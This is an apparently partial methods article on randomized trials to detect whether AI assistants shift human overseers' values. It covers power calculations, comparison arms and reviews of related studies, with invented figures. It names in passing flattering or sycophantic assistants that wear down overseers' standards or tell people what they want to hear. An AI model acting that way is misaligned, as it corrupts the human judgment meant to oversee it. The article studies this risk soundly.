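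Another option is to compare countries. Suppose approval among overseers in a country with little AI rises by 2 points over the same year. S would then be 3, provided that both countries would have changed equally without AI and that AI's influence doesn't cross the border. The study of Facebook's spread also assumed parallel trends, but it compared colleges within one country, which probably have more in common than two countries do. AI's influence could also cross the border through films, software and translated articles. If these raised approval in the comparison country, the estimate of S would be too low.

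Researchers can also look for changes that are distinctive of AI. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) tracked words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", in over a million hours of speech. They became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it is hard to think of another reason for a sudden preference for those particular words. But the study measured word choice rather than values, and the overall rise doesn't separate the effect on people who used ChatGPT themselves from the effect on people who picked up the words from others.

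A developer could look for a similar sign in verdicts. Suppose a new chatbot strongly prefers answers that end with an offer of further help, and people's approval of such answers had not been rising before its release. If approval jumped in AI-free offices soon after the release, AI would be a likely cause. To estimate S from that jump, the developer would have to assume that AI had changed other verdicts by a similar amount. This method would also miss any influence that built up too slowly to cause a jump.

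In the invented example, the old trend gives an estimate of 2 points for S, and the comparison country gives 3. The developer should report these estimates separately from the 6 points for own use and the 4 for colleagues' use, because random assignment supports only the 6 and the 4. If the developer only wants to decide whether to limit AI in its own offices, it may not need to know S, since that decision would hardly change AI's influence on the rest of society.

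## What would a combined trial look like, and how many overseers would it need?

Random doses of AI exposure require overseers who will accept whatever dose they are assigned. Randomized encouragement works with overseers who won't, but gives less precise results. Random start dates show how long an effect takes to appear. A developer with enough overseers could use all three methods in one trial.

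### A protocol for 200 offices

Suppose the developer of the invented panel is about to introduce a new AI assistant to 4,000 overseers in 200 offices of 20. (All figures in this protocol are invented.) A company of this size would probably introduce it in stages anyway, so the developer randomizes the order of the offices. Eighty offices get the assistant in May, 80 in September, and 40 the following May, after the last test. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called phased releases an underused and fairly cheap opportunity for this kind of research.

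Before the draw, the developer asks all the overseers whether they would accept whatever amount of use they are assigned, including none, and about one in seven agree. Once an office has started, software gives half of its volunteers no access and assigns the rest in equal numbers to 2, 5 or 10 hours a week. Everyone else can use the assistant as they like, but a random half also get private reminders and a free subscription for use at home. As in the earlier encouragement trial, 70% of those encouraged use AI regularly, compared with 40% of the others. A little over half of the overseers in each started office therefore use the assistant, while nobody in the waiting offices has it.

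The protocol has just two kinds of office, those where the developer assigns half the people to AI and those where it assigns none. Varying the share of users further could reveal how influence among colleagues grows, but Jiang and colleagues show that the more the shares differ, the less precisely a trial measures the effect of a person's own use. By their formula, assigning a quarter of people to AI in some offices and three-quarters in others would take about a third more overseers than assigning half everywhere. It would also achieve little here, because encouraging three-quarters of the free choosers instead of a quarter would raise their use only from 47.5% to 62.5%.

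Everyone judges anchor cases in January and then every four months until the end of the following April. They do this in a locked browser at the start of a working day, before using any AI. Each round uses a different, randomly chosen set of cases so that overseers can't repeat their earlier answers. The developer pays a random quarter of overseers to avoid AI for two weeks before their main test, in case recent conversations are still affecting their verdicts.

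### What to decide in advance

The primary outcome is how much the share of anchor cases an overseer approves changes from January to eight months after the office's start date. The main test is therefore in December for offices that start in May and in April for those that start in September. The developer compares people in the same office on the same date, so differences between December and April don't affect the comparison.

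Approval rates alone can't show whether overseers' values have changed or they have just become more lenient, so the developer should also ask them to choose between a candid answer and a helpful one, and to answer factual questions about each case. The developer should decide beforehand what would count as value drift. One possible rule is to count it as drift if AI users still choose the helpful answer more often than non-users after two weeks without AI, but give the same answers to the factual questions.

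The developer should record these decisions in a dated public registration before anyone starts. With five rounds of testing, four doses and two kinds of question, a developer who tested every combination would probably find a significant result somewhere by chance. In 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%. The registration should specify the comparisons, the doses, how to count hours of use, and how to treat people who leave. It should also state how large a direct effect the developer thinks the reminders could plausibly have. The developer can file the anchor cases under seal so that overseers can't look them up.

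This trial would compare volunteers across doses, and encouraged with unencouraged people among those who didn't volunteer. Testing both comparisons at the 5% level nearly doubles the risk of at least one false positive. The developer could test each at 2.5%, which would take about a fifth more overseers, or register the volunteers' comparison as the main one and treat the other as supporting evidence. The calculations below assume the second option.

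### From 98 overseers to 39,000

A trial has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For two equal arms and a 5% significance level, the usual formula is

overseers per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Suppose overseers' changes in approval have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Detecting a 6-point difference then takes 2 × 7.84 × 6.25 = 98 people per arm, if everyone follows their assignment.

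| How the trial changes AI use (all figures invented) | Difference between the arms | Overseers needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their assignment | 6 points | about 98 |
| Encouragement raises use by 30 points | 1.8 points | about 1,090 |
| Encouragement raises use by 5 points | 0.3 points | about 39,000 |

The effect on compliers is 6 points in every row, but the average difference between the groups shrinks when fewer people change their behaviour. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* explains that the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference in take-up. A trial that changes the behaviour of half the people needs 4 times as many participants as one that changes everyone's. The multiple is 100 for a tenth of people and 400 for the 5-point rise in the table.

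A developer can sometimes avoid this by leaving out people whose behaviour won't change. Suppose 90% of overseers already use AI, and encouragement would persuade half of the others to start. Recruiting everyone gives the 5-point rise in the table, but recruiting only current non-users gives a 50-point rise and needs 392 people per arm. The developer would have to screen about 7,800 overseers to find that many non-users, which is still far fewer than 78,000. This works only if the developer can identify non-users before assigning the encouragement.

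The volunteers' part of the invented trial needs far fewer people. With half of them at zero hours a week and the rest divided between 2, 5 and 10, about 360 volunteers are enough to detect a steady rise of 0.6 points per weekly hour. But the developer still wouldn't know whether 2 hours a week is safe. If the rise is linear, 2 hours adds only 1.2 points, and detecting a difference that small takes about 2,450 people in each of two arms.

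Most existing trials are far smaller. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Even if everyone complied, a trial with 55 people in each arm and the invented standard deviation could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more.

### Shared offices, missing people and extra cases

Overseers in the same office share a manager, gossip and perhaps a style guide, so their verdicts tend to change together. The intracluster correlation measures this as the proportion of all the variation that lies between offices. Suppose it is 0.1 in the invented panel. If the developer gave AI to everyone in some offices and nobody in others, each office of 20 would provide less information than 20 unrelated people, and the required number would grow by a factor of

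1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

That raises the number of overseers needed per arm from 98 to 284, or about 14 offices. Comparing overseers within the same office cancels out the influences they share, so the developer needs about 10% fewer overseers than if they shared none.

The correlation can vary a lot even within one study. In the Indian insurance trial, Jiang and colleagues estimated it for hospitalization as 0.42 midway through the study and 0.11 at the end. They calculated that a future trial would need 585 villages to detect a 5-point effect of a household's own insurance offer on the midway measure, and 323 on the final one. Detecting spillovers of the same size would take 2,230 and 857 villages, respectively. They attribute these higher numbers to the small share of the sample assigned to the middle of the three offer rates.

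In the invented trial, the developer measures AI's effect on whole offices by comparing those that have started with the 40 still waiting. The developer could detect a difference of about 3 points in average approval, which should be enough to pick up the 7-point effect in the earlier invented example, where half the people in the affected offices used AI. But the developer could make only a rough estimate of how much of the effect came from colleagues.

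If a fifth of the overseers drop out, the developer has to recruit 123 people to finish with 98. Extra recruits don't remove the bias that arises when the people who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose a fifth of the no-AI group quit, as some of METR's developers might have done if they had joined its trial, and that these people would have risen by 14 points on average. The whole group would have risen by 9, so those who stay rise by only 7.75. The AI group rises by 15, so the estimated effect is 7.25 points instead of 6.

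It would help to pay people to take the final test even if they have stopped following their assignment or left the company. The developer should also report how much the answer changes under different assumptions about anyone still missing. Jiang and colleagues list missing outcomes in trials with spillovers as an unsolved problem.

The developer can also reduce the required number of overseers by collecting more verdicts from each one. Part of the 15-point standard deviation comes from chance in individual verdicts. If an overseer judges 50 cases in each round, and each verdict is as uncertain as a coin flip, the change in his or her approval rate has a standard deviation of 10 points from chance alone. Chance then accounts for 100 of the total variance of 225 (the square of 15). Judging 100 cases in each round halves the variance from chance and cuts the required number from 98 to 76 per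 arm. Even with unlimited cases, the developer would need 54 per arm, because overseers really do change by different amounts. Longer tests also tire overseers, who may then become careless.

By these calculations, the encouragement part of the invented trial needs 2,180 people and the dose part about 360. To allow for a fifth of them leaving, the trial would enroll about 3,200 people, or 160 offices, and the 40 waiting offices would bring the total to 4,000 people. If the encouragement raised use by only 5 points, researchers would learn little about the people who choose freely, even from a trial this large, though the volunteers' results would still be informative.

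### Compared with what?

The waiting offices show what overseers do without the assistant, but the developer could choose another comparison. Some overseers could read a fixed AI-written text about each difficult case, as in Rahman and colleagues' study, or discuss the case with coworkers for as long as others spend with the assistant.

Suppose, with invented figures, that approval rises by 15 points with the assistant, 9 with nothing in its place, 10 with the fixed text and 12 with human discussion. The effect of AI is then 6 points compared with nothing, 5 compared with the fixed text and 3 compared with human discussion. The 6 points include any effect of spending more time on hard cases. Comparing AI with the fixed text removes the effect of reading AI-written points about a case, but not the effect of having a conversation. Comparing it with human discussion removes much of the conversation's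 effect too.

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that researchers should always ask, "Compared to what?", because a chatbot's effect depends on what people would have done otherwise. In one experiment he describes, 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it. The experiment had no comparison with friends or family, who might have helped more.

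Tappin makes the same point about learning. People who used ChatGPT to explore crime rates and vaccine safety ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who did no research, but not more accurate than people who searched the internet. He argues that anyone studying how chatbots affect society should compare chatbot use with whatever it replaces. Researchers therefore need data on what it replaces.

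If the invented developer is deciding whether to introduce the assistant, it should compare the assistant with normal work, including whatever conversations overseers already have. It could ask overseers in the waiting offices to keep brief diaries of how they settle hard cases. If it wants to know whether a chatbot changes values in ways that talking to a colleague wouldn't, it needs the discussion arm. That arm would make the trial much larger, because detecting the invented 3-point difference takes 392 people per arm.

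Even the diaries could become outdated. Tappin points out that widespread adoption changes the alternatives to AI, since the friend someone would have called may be busy with a chatbot. Likewise, an overseer in a waiting office might ask for a colleague's opinion and get one that came from AI.

### Can human discussion separate learning from corruption?

A change in an overseer's values may be good or bad. She may have heard a good argument she hadn't considered, or a flattering assistant may have worn down her standards. Either could produce a lasting 6-point rise in approval. To tell them apart, a developer needs some idea of what makes a change good.

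*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) suggests using deliberative polls. In these polls, researchers record the opinions of a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefings, discuss policies in small groups and question competing experts. People who disagree about which way opinion should move may still agree that this is a fair way to change minds.

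Hewitt and his co-authors compared four such polls, held in the US between 2019 and 2023, with a new experiment on 4,088 Americans. Each participant talked to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters, chosen at random, discussed one of the polls' topics, such as tax reform or rules for chatbots, and the rest discussed travel. Across 65 proposals, the average opinion of people who discussed the topic with AI tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. The researchers found no such pattern among people who talked about travel, so using a chatbot or answering the questions twice doesn't explain it.

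But the AI conversations didn't bring people closer together. In the polls on US policy, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while in the AI conversations it hardly changed. Individual opinions spread out slightly after the conversations, but not significantly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

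Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt wrote *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* as a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, which helped fund the project. They acknowledge that a model could move people in the "right" direction for the wrong reasons, such as faulty or one-sided arguments. An AI might also move someone the other way with accurate information that nobody mentioned at the poll. They therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and don't recommend training models to match the polls.

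The AI experiment took place years after some of the polls and with different participants. A trial could improve on this comparison by randomly assigning overseers to AI or human deliberation at the same time. The developer could also give both groups the same factual briefing, so that the AI users wouldn't change simply because they knew more.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that approval of case A, the helpful answer that leaves the bad news until the end, rises by 9 points in the AI group and 2 in the deliberation group. If both groups know the same facts, the developer has good reason to read the AI conversations and look for flattery or missing arguments. It could then show a random half of the AI users the strongest argument for candour. If their approval of case A fell, their earlier verdicts had probably depended on hearing only one side, although they might just be swayed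 by whichever argument they heard last.

If approval rose by 9 points in both groups, corruption by AI would be less likely but still possible, because overseers who discuss cases together can also talk each other into lower standards. Deliberation helps detect influence specific to AI, but the developer still has to judge whether the reasons people give for their new verdicts are good.

### What experienced researchers would worry about

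All but one of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts in July and August 2025 were randomized trials comparing AI access with a control group. Some control participants could use only internet search or other non-AI tools, while others could consult human experts. One interviewee noted that participants always have some technology, so an AI effect is always relative to it. Programmers, for example, had autocomplete before AI assistants. The developer in the invented trial should therefore record which chatbots people in the waiting offices already use.

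Cheating is harder to prevent in long, realistic trials than in short laboratory ones. The researchers also point out that strong performance rewards can encourage cheating, because participants without AI have more to gain by using it secretly. The invented developer should therefore pay people for completing the anchor cases and reporting their AI use honestly, not for agreeing with a preferred verdict. Having everyone in an office start on the same date also keeps new users apart from people still waiting for access.

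Overseers will usually know that they are using AI, but the developer can still hide each overseer's group from the people who score written explanations and analyse the results. The developer could also ask overseers in January how they expect AI to affect their judgment, then check whether the effect appears only among those who expected one.

Paskov and colleagues point out that if the model changes during a trial, such as the hypothetical 16-month one here, the trial will measure the effect of a changing system. One expert had noticed a supposedly unchanged model refusing more requests after an update, so the developer should give the model a standard set of questions every week, even if it is supposed to stay fixed. Overseers also get better at using AI. Even if the model is identical, those who start in September may have learned more about chatbots elsewhere than the May starters had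 when they began.

The interviews are evidence of what experienced researchers find difficult, but they don't measure how often these problems distort results. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and most of the studies measured how well people performed tasks. A trial of values has the added problem that the developer has no answer key for its main outcome.

### Has anyone run such a trial?

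As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned working overseers to AI use and then measured whether their values changed. The closest studies include some parts of this design.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied three reviewers scoring an AI agent that conducts job interviews. The reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews over five months. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined, the agent's apparent improvement flattened. After adjusting for which reviewer scored which interviews, the researchers estimated that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

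That adjustment assumes each reviewer's strictness stayed the same over time. If both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, the agent would have seemed to improve even if it hadn't. A fall in support tickets about interviews suggests that at least some of the improvement was real. But without anchor cases or random assignment of reviewers to different amounts of exposure, the study can't show whether working with the agent changed the reviewers.

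Other studies examine raters who get help from AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave ten separate groups of online raters different kinds of AI help with checking facts, including a debate between two AI answers. Each person took part for one to three hours, and the researchers measured accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI had suggested. Those with more negative attitudes to AI corrected more labels and were more accurate overall, though they also changed more labels that were already right. The researchers didn't assign those attitudes, so the study can't show whether they caused the differences.

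Longer trials are under way with the general public. Cao et al. (2026), in *Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment in Latin America that gives people different AI tools and follows their political attitudes for several weeks. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a randomized trial of whether months of AI use change how people see and treat each other. Both trials are due to end in December 2026.

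In *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, Oh proposes a six-month experiment with 600 to 900 people in three groups. One would have no access to the study's chatbot, one would use it freely, and one would use a version instructed to present several perspectives. With full compliance and the invented panel's standard deviation, groups of 200 to 300 could detect differences of about 3.5 to 4 points. Oh expects that some of the control group may use other AI tools, which would shrink the differences.

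### What different results would mean

The invented trial could produce many combinations of results. The next table assumes each difference is too large to be due to chance, except where noted.

| Pattern of results | What it supports | Rival explanation left standing |
|---|---|---|
| More AI leads volunteers to choose helpful answers over candid ones, even after two weeks without it, and factual answers don't differ | AI use changed how much overseers value candour and helpfulness | They changed their minds about facts the questions didn't cover |
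| AI users approve more answers of every kind, but choose between pairs as non-users do | AI use made them more lenient | They sincerely hold a lower standard, or they are just judging less carefully |
| Users and non-users differ on a working day, but not after two weeks without AI | Recent conversations affect verdicts temporarily | The two weeks gave users other influences, such as more talks with colleagues |
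| Encouraged people approve more, but volunteers at every dose match those at zero | The reminders changed verdicts directly | AI affects people who wouldn't volunteer for a dose, but not those who would |
| Approval rises with dose among volunteers, but encouraged and unencouraged people don't detectably differ | AI affects the volunteers | It affects the others too, but encouragement changed too few people's use |
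| Approval rises more in offices with AI than in waiting offices, but users and non-users in the same office match | AI's influence spreads between colleagues | Something else that came with the assistant, such as staff training, changed everyone |
| The gap between users and non-users grows at the same rate after both start dates | The effect builds up with use | Non-users became stricter in reaction to their colleagues' growing use |
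| The gap jumps in the same month in offices with different start dates | An event that month, such as a model update, changed the effect of AI | News about AI that month affected users and non-users differently |
| AI and human deliberation change verdicts on the same cases by similar amounts | Overseers responded to arguments that people also find persuasive | Both groups made the same mistake |
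| Approval rises equally everywhere, including the waiting offices | Background change explains most of the rise | AI changed society as a whole, or people in the waiting offices used other chatbots |
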